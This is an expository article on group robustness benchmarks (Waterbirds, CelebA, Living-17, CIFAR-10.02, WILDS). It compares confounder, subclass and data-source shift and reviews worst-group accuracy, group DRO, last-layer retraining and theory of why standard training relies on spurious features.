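# Confounder, subclass and data-source shift in group robustness benchmarks, and how they differ in difficulty

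## Groups, worst-group accuracy and three kinds of shift

Group robustness is a classifier's ability to do well on every meaningful subset of its data, not only on the data as a whole. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed task and scoring method. In Waterbirds, one of the most common benchmarks, the task is to classify pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds.

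A classifier trained on Waterbirds may well label a gull in front of a bamboo forest as a landbird, even though gulls are waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in training appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A network can therefore classify most of its training pictures correctly from the background alone, but this shortcut fails on pictures like the gull in the forest.

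The class is what the classifier has to predict. A group is a subset of the data on which researchers measure accuracy separately. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy is the share of all pictures that a classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the share it gets right in the group where it does worst. On data with the same mix as the training set, a classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right about 95% of the time (4,555 of 4,795 pictures), but it would be wrong about every waterbird on land. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way were less extreme, with 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

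To write this down, let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$, let $\alpha_g$ be that group's share of the data, and let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be 1 if the classifier $f$ labels the input $x$ wrongly and 0 if it gives the true label $y$. Average error and worst-group error are then

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x), y)], \qquad L_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

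Accuracy is one minus error in both cases. In the average, a group's error counts only in proportion to $\alpha_g$, which for waterbirds on land is 56/4,795, or 1.2%. A classifier could misread all of them and lose little more than one point of average accuracy. The maximum has no such weights. (The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the group accuracies by their training shares before they report an average.)

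Worst-group error is also an upper bound on average error, however the group proportions change after training, because the mixture of groups with the highest error always consists of a single group. This bound holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds changed.

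The accuracy gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. It is 37.3 for the networks above. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, call a classifier group robust when the gap is small. The gap should be read alongside worst-group accuracy, because a classifier that is equally bad on every group has a gap of zero.

### Three kinds of shift

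Zhang and Ré tested pretrained models on nine group robustness benchmarks, which they sorted by how the groups within each class differ. Here, "shift" means a difference in distribution between groups that share a label.

Under confounder shift, the groups differ in an attribute that predicts the label in most training examples and misleads in the rest. Waterbirds is the standard example. The background is the spurious attribute: it correlates with the label without defining it. The properties that do define the label, such as the shape of the bird, are the core features. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the condition in terms of probabilities. A correlation between an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ is spurious if, in training,

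$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}}),$$

while in the test data the two sides are equal. In words, the label carries information about the attribute during training, over and above the core features $x_{\text{core}}$, and that information is gone at test time.

Under subclass shift, the groups are finer categories inside one labelled class. Living-17, for example, has 17 broad classes of living things, and its class "ape" includes gibbons and gorillas. The task is difficult because the classifier must give these two animals the same label even though they look rather different. The dataset was not designed to make gibbons resemble another class.

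In data-source shift, groups share a class but come from separate collections. Zhang and Ré's example is CIFAR-10.02, which merges CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the separately collected CIFAR-10.2, so some of its airplanes come from one set and some from the other. The group label records only which set an image came from, not how the two sets differ. They may differ in many properties, or in none that a person would notice.

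These categories describe how researchers drew the groups, and one dataset can fit more than one of them. The waterbirds in Waterbirds include gulls, pelicans and mallards, which are subclasses that nobody scores separately. A data source can also become a confounder. If most of the images from one hospital show sick patients, any mark its scanner leaves on them predicts disease. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a real case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues instead classify shifts by which proportions are skewed in training, and find three of their four basic types in Waterbirds.

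The word "confounder" is used more loosely here than in causal inference, where it means roughly a common cause of a treatment and an outcome (UC Davis course notes, *Chapter 7*). For example, a mother's age affects both her child's birth order and the risk of Down syndrome, so birth order and Down syndrome are associated even if neither causes the other. "Common cause" is itself a simplification. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, found that the field had a clear formal definition of confounding but no agreed definition of a confounder, and that several candidate definitions failed basic requirements.

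The causal-inference sense of "confounder" does not fit Waterbirds neatly, because the dataset has no treatment and its designers created the correlation between bird type and background. In other datasets, a correlation between an attribute and the label may come from sample selection. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the sample. Benchmark papers call the correlated attribute a confounder in all these cases.

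"Spurious" has a similar history. Statisticians use it for a correlation that is not causal, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts from this meaning and then defines a spurious correlation in machine learning as an association between a class label and an attribute that does not determine it. The second definition is more useful for benchmarks because researchers can check it without establishing causation.

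### Groups that appear in training and groups that do not

However the groups differ, it also matters whether all of them appear in the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets from applications such as tumour detection and wildlife monitoring, distinguishes these two settings.

In the seen-group setting, every test group also appears in training, but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, and the usual aim is to keep the largest group error low. In the unseen-group setting, the test groups are absent from training. For example, a tumour detector may be trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then used at another. Koh and colleagues call this domain generalization, and the usual aim is a low average error on the new data. The distinction is not always clear, because a group may be present in training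 but extremely rare, and some datasets mix the two settings. In one WILDS task on satellite images, the test set covers new years but regions already seen in training.

Papers use the term "subpopulation shift" in different senses. In *BREEDS*, the family of benchmarks that includes Living-17, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) use it for subpopulations that are entirely missing from training. In their example, a model that has seen only poodles and terriers under the label "dog" must recognize a Dalmatian. Yang and colleagues call this problem attribute generalization and describe it as "harder but more ubiquitous in real data". In their notation, $p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some attribute $a$ that occurs in the test data.

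Zhang and Ré work only with seen groups, so they added 5% of the images of each held-out subclass to the Living-17 training data. The name Living-17 therefore refers to two different tests. In the original, a model has to recognize as an ape an animal it has never seen labeled as one, while in the adapted version it has trained on some examples. This affects which remedies are possible, because a training method can give extra weight to a rare group but not to one that is missing from the training data.

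### Ways to train and use a classifier

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

In practice, $\ell$ is here a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which penalizes low confidence in the right label. The objective does not depend on groups, and nothing in it discourages the use of a spurious attribute. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on spurious correlations and test loss, which implies that this reliance can improve performance on data like the training set.

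A typical neural network classifier turns its input into an embedding, a vector that represents the input, and a final linear layer computes the class scores from that vector. Embeddings from a large pretrained model often work well enough to reuse on tasks the model was not trained for. Much of Zhang and Ré's work uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which maps images and text into the same vector space. They compare three ways of classifying with such embeddings while keeping the model fixed.

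Zero-shot classification needs no training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "photo of a waterbird", and the model embeds the descriptions and the picture. If $\hat{u}$ is the embedding of the picture and $\hat{v}_c$ is the embedding of the description of class $c$, both scaled to length one, the model predicts the class with the largest dot product $\hat{u}^\top \hat{v}_c$. This is the class whose description is nearest to the picture in the embedding space.

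A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the fixed embeddings. It draws flat boundaries between the classes and can only weight the information already in the vectors. An adapter is a small network, here of two layers, which transforms each embedding $u$ into

$$f_\phi(u) = W_2^\top \sigma(W_1^\top u),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the trained weights. The result then goes through the zero-shot procedure in place of the original embedding. Zhang and Ré train their baseline probes and adapters with ERM, so both can pick up an imbalance in the benchmark's training set. Zero-shot classification cannot, because it never uses that set. If it fails on a group, the cause must lie in the pretraining or in the wording of the descriptions.

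Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) changes the objective. It minimizes the training loss of the worst group:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)],$$

where $\hat{P}_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network in proportion to those weights. It requires a group label for every training example. It also requires some restraint on the network, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or an early end to training. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, and then the loss of the worst group is already close to zero and the new objective has nothing left to correct.

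Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes less computation. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set with equally sized groups. When the groups are unknown, one can balance the classes instead. They found that ordinary networks often learn the core features well even when their predictions depend on the spurious ones, so the problem is mainly how the last layer weights them. However, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers.

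Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature use group labels to tune their settings, even those that train without them.

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that existing algorithms improve robustness under certain types of shift but not others. This suggests that the kind of shift matters, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The subclasses of Living-17 are of nearly equal size in Zhang and Ré's version, while waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by almost 19 to 1. A poor score on waterbirds on land might therefore come from the misleading background or from the rarity of such examples. This raises the question of whether the kind of shift itself makes a task harder and, if so, whether that is true of every model or only of those trained in a particular way.

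## How the benchmarks define and fill their groups

Researchers who build a group robustness benchmark have to decide what separates the groups and how many training examples each group gets. The designers of Waterbirds could set both fairly freely because they made the images themselves. In the other eight benchmarks that Zhang and Ré use, the group sizes are mostly determined by existing images and texts.

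### Crossing the classes with an attribute

The birds in Waterbirds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs, each with a species label and a mask marking the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then used the masks to cut out the birds and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a separate dataset of location photographs. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

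The 95% rule applies within each class, which gives these training counts:

| | On land | On water | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Each mismatched group makes up 5% of its class, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Waterbirds on land are therefore rare both because there are fewer waterbirds overall and because most of them are shown on water. A classifier that favoured "landbird" only because most training pictures show landbirds would also do badly on this group, even if it ignored the background.

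Only the training set is skewed. Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of CUB's training photographs as a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as how long to train. Within each class, they split the validation birds equally between land and water, as they did in the test set. If the validation set had the training set's skew, only about 14 of its roughly 1,200 pictures would show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues note that a skewed validation set might make tuning for worst-group accuracy harder and noisier, and that people with real data would usually have one.

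CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces with labels for attributes such as hair colour, eyeglasses and smiling. Sagawa and colleagues used the pictures unaltered, with blond hair as the class and recorded gender as the spurious attribute, so there are again four groups. Of the 162,770 training pictures, 24,267 show blond people, of whom 22,880 are women and 1,387 are men. Men are thus 5.7% of the blond class, close to the 5% that the designers chose for Waterbirds. But this group, the smallest in CelebA, has about 25 times as many training examples as the smallest group in Waterbirds. The designers also could not balance the test set as they had for Waterbirds, because they could not produce more photographs of blond men.

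The researchers chose gender as the attribute, though CelebA's labels would allow many others. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a less exact choice. They replaced gender with a related label, "wearing lipstick", and added eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face, which they considered irrelevant. Five yes-or-no attributes and two classes give 64 groups. A network trained with group DRO on these 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four, compared with 86.7% when training used the original groups and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO therefore still worked fairly well with roughly defined groups, but worst-group accuracy has no meaning until someone has fixed the list of groups.

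CivilComments-WILDS applies the same scheme to text. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the attribute is the mention of a demographic identity, such as "female" or "LGBTQ". Zhang and Ré list eight identity groups and count the size of each within each class, which makes 16 combinations. These groups can overlap because a comment can mention several identities, whereas a Waterbirds picture has exactly one background.

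### Regrouping the classes of ImageNet

BREEDS creates groups by merging several narrow ImageNet classes into one broad class, or superclass. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, such as "gibbon" and "garter snake". The original labels can serve as group labels, so nobody has to annotate the images again.

ImageNet's classes already belong to the WordNet hierarchy, but Santurkar and colleagues found it unsuitable for this purpose because it groups things by meaning rather than appearance. An umbrella and a roof both fall under "covering", though they look nothing alike. The branch for dogs is 25 times as large as the branch for cats, so depth in the hierarchy doesn't reliably show how specific a category is. Some entries also have more than one parent, which would produce overlapping classes.

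They therefore corrected the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract entries such as "covering", moved categories of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", to the same level, and removed ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. Every entry in the corrected hierarchy has one parent.

The remaining steps are automatic. Every entry at a chosen level of the hierarchy becomes a superclass, unless it has too few ImageNet classes beneath it. The same number of subclasses is drawn at random from each superclass, and these are split at random into a source half for training and a target half for testing.

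Living-17 uses the fifth level of the branch for living things. It has 17 superclasses with four subclasses each, two source and two target, which makes 68 subclasses in all. Four of the superclasses look like this:

| Superclass | Source subclasses | Target subclasses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ape | gibbon, orangutan | gorilla, chimpanzee |
| Bear | sloth bear, American black bear | polar bear, brown bear |
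| Snake | night snake, garter snake | sea snake, boa constrictor |
| Wolf | coyote, red wolf | white wolf, timber wolf |

Nonliving-26 is built the same way for objects, with 26 superclasses such as "boat" and "fence". Two larger tasks, Entity-13 and Entity-30, use higher levels of the hierarchy and have 20 and 8 subclasses per superclass, respectively. Neither is among Zhang and Ré's nine benchmarks.

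A random split can be easy or hard, depending on how closely the source animals resemble the target animals. Santurkar and colleagues also built easier splits by choosing source and target subclasses that are close together in the hierarchy, and harder splits by choosing ones that are far apart. The difficulty of subclass shift can therefore vary even within one dataset and one set of superclasses.

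A study with crowdworkers also checked that the superclasses make sense to people. Crowdworkers saw 20 source images from each of two unnamed superclasses, then assigned new images to one of the two sets. On Living-17, they were as accurate on target images as on source images, within the margin of error. People can therefore recognize unfamiliar members of these categories by sight, so it is reasonable to expect a model to do the same.

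BREEDS takes all its images from one dataset, which largely avoids differences in how they were collected, but it does not control what else appears in them. Photographs of sea snakes presumably show more water than those of boa constrictors, and those of polar bears more snow than those of brown bears. A model that fails on a subclass may therefore have trouble with the animal, its surroundings or both.

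### Two versions of Living-17

The original Living-17 keeps its 34 target subclasses out of training, whereas Zhang and Ré include them and measure worst-group accuracy over all 68 subclasses. According to their appendix, they add 5% of the images in each target group to the source groups.

The group sizes in the same appendix do not fit that description. Most ImageNet classes have 1,300 training images, and Zhang and Ré put 80% of the images into training and the rest into validation. A source subclass should therefore have about 1,040 training images, and a target subclass that contributed only 5% of its images should have about 52. But the appendix lists 1,009 images for the smallest group and 1,076 for the largest.

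These sizes are what one would expect if every subclass, source or target, had contributed all of its images. In a random 80% split, the number of images drawn from a subclass of 1,300 has a standard deviation of about 14, so a range of roughly 1,009 to 1,076 across 68 subclasses is unsurprising. A second passage in the appendix also fits this reading, since it describes pooling all the data outside the official test sets and splitting the pool 80 to 20, with no mention of 5%. The published version of the paper repeats the near-equal sizes, and Zhang and Ré use Living-17 in it as their example of balanced training data. Nonliving-26 has the same problem, since its smallest group has 712 images and the 5% rule would leave at most about 50.

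The sizes are therefore probably right, and the 5% sentence is probably wrong or left over from an earlier set-up. This is an inference from the numbers, and only the code that built the splits could confirm it.

With 5% of the target images, images from source subclasses would outnumber those from target subclasses by about 20 to 1, close to the ratio of waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land. Living-17 and Waterbirds would then be a fairly good pair for comparing subclass shift with confounder shift at equal rarity. With all the images, Living-17 has no rare group, so a trained model's poor score on one of its subclasses would have to be explained by something other than rarity. Zero-shot results are the same in both cases.

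### Merging two datasets

The data-source benchmarks are the simplest to build. Besides CIFAR-10.02, Zhang and Ré use CIFAR-10.001, which merges CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, another later set of images of the same ten classes. Each benchmark has 20 groups, one for each combination of class and source.

The sources are more alike than the term "data source" may suggest. The files released with *CIFAR 10.2*, by Lu, Nott and colleagues, contain images of 32 by 32 pixels and list each image's position in 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was also drawn. The old and new images thus share a resolution and a parent collection, and differ mainly in who selected them, when and how. Data from two hospitals with different scanners and patients would probably differ more. Models tend to score somewhat lower on the newer images, but the published version of Zhang and Ré's paper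 has an appendix section headed "Lack of group shift in CIFAR-10.02".

The listed sizes are questionable here too, so the ratios for both merged datasets are only approximate. For CIFAR-10.02, Zhang and Ré give 4,039 images in the largest group and 431 in the smallest. The larger figure fits CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, since 80% of that is 4,000. But CIFAR-10.2 has 10,000 training images, so if its ten classes are about equal in size, 80% would be about 800 images per class, and the imbalance would be 5 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. In CIFAR-10.001, the largest group has only 1,000 images, although CIFAR-10 is the larger source there as well. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so this entry may describe test data.

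### The nine benchmarks side by side

The table below gives the group sizes Zhang and Ré list and the ratio of the largest to the smallest. The number of groups in each dataset follows from their descriptions.

| Benchmark | Kind of shift, as filed | Groups | Smallest group | Largest group | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Confounder | 4 (2 classes × 2 backgrounds) | 56 | 1,057 | 19 |
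| CelebA | Confounder | 4 (2 classes × 2 genders) | 1,387 | 22,880 | 16 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Confounder | 16 (2 classes × 8 identities) | 1,003 | 4,962 | 5 |
| Living-17 | Subclass | 68 (17 classes × 4 subclasses) | 1,009 | 1,076 | 1.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | Subclass | 104 (26 classes × 4 subclasses) | 712 | 1,043 | 1.5 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Subclass | 5 regions | 1,582 | 34,816 | 22 |
| Amazon-WILDS | Subclass | one per product category | 110 | 496,127 | 4,510 |
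| CIFAR-10.001 | Data source | 20 (10 classes × 2 sources) | 114 | 1,000 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Data source | 20 (10 classes × 2 sources) | 431 | 4,039 | 9 |

For seven of the nine benchmarks, the sizes compare groups within a class. Both numbers in the Waterbirds row are counts of waterbirds, so the largest group shown is 1,057 rather than the 3,498 landbirds on land. Both numbers for CelebA are counts of blond people. For FMoW-WILDS and Amazon-WILDS, each number is the size of a whole group across all its classes.

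As with Waterbirds and Living-17, the kind of shift and the degree of imbalance vary together across the whole collection. All three confounder benchmarks are imbalanced, while the two built from BREEDS are close to balanced. The number of groups also differs, from 4 to 104.

The most likely exceptions to this link are FMoW-WILDS and Amazon-WILDS, which Zhang and Ré classify as subclass shift although their groups are very unequal in size. These two benchmarks also have the most disputable classifications.

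### Where the categories blur

FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images in 62 categories of buildings and land use, such as airports and zoos. The groups are five regions of the world: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. (Zhang and Ré use only test images from the same period as the training images, which removes the original benchmark's shift in years.)

The label "subclass shift" is understandable here, because airports in Africa and Europe may look different from above. But a region is not a finer category of airport in the way that a gibbon is a kind of ape, because the same five regions cut across all 62 classes. Region works just as well as an attribute, like the background in Waterbirds. If some kinds of building are much more common in one region's training images than in another's, a network could use the local vegetation or street pattern as a clue to the label, which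 would be confounder shift. Region could also count as a source, since a continent, like a hospital, is a place where someone collected data.

Because each regional group contains every class, its accuracy also depends on which classes are common in it. If a network classifies airports well and small office buildings badly, and does so equally in every region, the region with the largest share of office buildings will have the lowest accuracy. Accuracy can therefore differ between regions even if airports and offices look the same in all of them. This cannot happen in Living-17, where every group belongs to a single class.

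Amazon-WILDS has similar problems. Zhang and Ré reduced its one-to-five-star product ratings to two classes by counting one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, and discarding three-star reviews. The groups are product categories such as books and electronics. Positive reviews of novels and of headphones could count as two subclasses of "positive review", since they use different words to express approval. But if 90% of book reviews and 70% of electronics reviews were positive, mentioning a plot would be evidence for a positive label. The product category would then work much as a demographic identity does in CivilComments-WILDS. Both datasets have two classes and group short texts by what they mention, yet Amazon-WILDS is listed under subclass shift and CivilComments-WILDS under confounder shift.

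Counting the labels in each group would help settle such cases. If each class has about the same share in every group, the group attribute alone cannot help predict the label, and calling it a confounder would be hard to justify. If the shares differ a lot, the attribute can serve as a shortcut, whatever the benchmark calls it. The counts would not distinguish a subclass from a data source, because that difference depends on how people collected the data, not on its statistics.

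Without FMoW-WILDS and Amazon-WILDS, the subclass category contains only Living-17 and Nonliving-26. Both come from ImageNet, use the same corrected hierarchy, and are nearly balanced in the form that Zhang and Ré appear to have used.

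## Theory: what ordinary training learns under each kind of shift

The group counts in a benchmark show how strongly each group attribute predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird well. In Living-17, the subclass determines the label, and in CIFAR-10.02, an image's source probably doesn't predict its label. Most of the theory concerns the Waterbirds case and explains fairly well why ordinary training fails there. It explains much less about subclasses, partly because its usual assumptions exclude them.

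### Splitting a prediction into three factors

Yang and colleagues treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}, a)} \cdot P(y).$$

The chain rule of probability splits the numerator into $P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ and the denominator into $P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$. Regrouping the terms produces three factors:

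$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

Yang and colleagues assume that the core factor is the same in training and test data, so only the other two can mislead. The attribute factor exceeds 1 when the attribute is more common with label $y$ than the core features alone would predict, and it then raises the classifier's confidence in $y$. They define four basic shifts:

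| Basic shift | In training | In the test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | The attribute factor is far above 1 for some label | The attribute factor is 1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Within a class, one attribute value is far more common than another | The values are equally common |
| Class imbalance | One label is far more common than another | The labels are equally common |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute value never occurs | That value occurs |

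One dataset can combine several of these kinds of shift. CelebA has a spurious correlation and class imbalance. CivilComments, which Zhang and Ré classify as confounder shift, has attribute and class imbalance but no marked spurious correlation in this scheme. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme in its work on group robustness.

The background-only rule for Waterbirds is right on 95.0% of the training pictures but wrong on all 240 in the two mismatched groups. A real network also uses the bird's appearance, which in those groups has to outweigh the odds set by the class and background. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and a land background is 18.9 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 62 to 1 against "waterbird" for any picture with a land background (3,498 landbirds to 56 waterbirds). For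 a landbird on water, the odds against the right answer are only 5.7 to 1, because landbirds are more common overall.

Suppose a photograph is blurred, and the visible shape is 20 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If the background is independent of the bird's appearance within each class, a classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities would predict "waterbird" in front of a lake and "landbird" in front of a forest. These predictions give the highest expected accuracy on data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set. Some errors on waterbirds on land would therefore occur even without a flaw in training, because the bird itself is hard to identify.

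### How much the group attribute reveals about the label

Mutual information measures the strength of the link between an attribute $A$ and the label $Y$. It is the number of bits by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, $I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$, where $H$ is entropy. Yang and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{norm } I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}.$$

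In Waterbirds, the uncertainty about the label is 0.78 bits, and knowing the background removes 0.54 of them. The normalized mutual information is 0.67, compared with 0.11 for gender and hair colour in CelebA and 0.02 for CivilComments.

However, a low value does not mean that a model will do well on the worst group. Only 24% of the women in CelebA's training set are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is no better than ignoring gender. But non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, so the odds against a man being blond are almost as high as the odds against a bird on land being a waterbird. Yang and colleagues point out that the measure also does not account for how easily a network can detect the attribute in the input.

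The same formula gives a misleadingly high number for subclasses. Every gibbon is an ape, so the subclass removes all uncertainty about the label. For 68 equal-sized subclasses in 17 classes, the normalized mutual information is 0.80, higher than for Waterbirds. Yet a network can safely recognize gibbons and label them as apes, because gibbons will still be apes in the test data. High mutual information indicates a risk only where the link between attribute and label can change.

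Yang and colleagues leave the entry for Living-17 blank because they find it hard to define an "attribute" for it. They use the original version, so they list the dataset under attribute generalization. For a subclass missing from training, the numerator and denominator of the attribute factor are both zero in training, so the decomposition gives no prediction. In the balanced version that Zhang and Ré appear to have used, none of the four basic shifts applies. An accuracy gap there has to come from the core factor, for example because some animals look more like another class.

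A source that contributes the same share of images to every class has zero mutual information with the label. CIFAR-10.02 should be close to this if CIFAR-10.2 has classes of about equal size. It still has attribute imbalance, because the older source has several times as many images. Yang and colleagues write that such imbalance lowers a classifier's confidence on rare attributes, but this does not follow from their decomposition alone. If the source is independent of the label given the core features, its rarity shrinks the numerator and denominator of the attribute factor equally, so the factor stays at 1. Any harm must then come from learning with few examples of the rare source.

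The data source becomes a confounder when the shares from each source differ between classes. CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from two collections so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. The normalized mutual information between hospital and class is still only 0.13, mostly because pneumonia is rare in the data (about 1.5% of images). If pneumonia were as common there as waterbirds are in Waterbirds, the same 90% rule would give about 0.48.

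### Why training takes a shortcut it does not need

Networks trained with ERM rely on backgrounds even in tasks where shape looks sufficient to determine the class. Uncertainty about the core features cannot fully explain this. If a bird's shape determines its class, the core factor for the wrong class is zero, and the background should not change the prediction.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied this puzzle with deliberately easy tasks. The core features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in training and test data. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core features. It takes only two values in training, and it has its own input coordinate, so the model does not have to separate it from the core features.

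The simplest such task has four kinds of point, with a core coordinate of $\pm 1$ and a background coordinate of $\pm \mathcal{B}$. The max-margin classifier is the linear boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points, and gradient descent on the usual losses approaches it if training continues forever. It gives the background no weight on these four points, however rare the mismatched points are. A strong correlation is therefore not enough to cause the failure, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two further factors, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

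Geometric skew arises because real examples vary within a class. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weight vector on the core features that classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that does so on the mismatched examples alone. On image data, these weights grow with the number of examples, perhaps because a larger sample contains harder cases. When few examples are mismatched, $w_{\text{min}}$ is therefore much smaller than $w_{\text{all}}$.

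The max-margin classifier is also the one with the smallest total weights, and this gives it a cheap option. It can use the background for the matched majority and add modest core weights for the mismatched minority. With the background coded as $\pm 1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

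If $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ are equal, the upper bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ is zero and the classifier does not favour the shortcut. If $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is less than a sixteenth of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, then $w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds one half. Flipping the background changes the score by $2w_{\text{sp}}$, which in this case is enough to misclassify the examples on the margin. The lower bound is weaker when the ratio of the norms is between a sixteenth and a quarter, and uninformative above a quarter.

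Statistical skew arises because training stops before the model unlearns its early reliance on the background. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first update moves the background weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of matched examples. In Waterbirds, $p$ is 95%, so this factor is 0.9. Later updates could undo this, but they shrink as the model fits the data. In tasks without geometric skew, the background's contribution relative to the core features falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and more slowly the larger $p$ is. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

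To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

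Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, assume that the core features are noisy. A model large enough to fit all its training data can memorize whatever its features fail to explain. It has to memorize a fixed fraction of all $n$ examples if it relies on the core features, but only the $n_{\text{min}}$ examples whose spurious feature doesn't match the label if it relies on a less noisy spurious feature. In their linear model, the squared norm of the weights grows with the number of memorized examples, so the classifier with the smallest norm relies on the spurious feature when $n_{\text{min}}$ is far below $n$.

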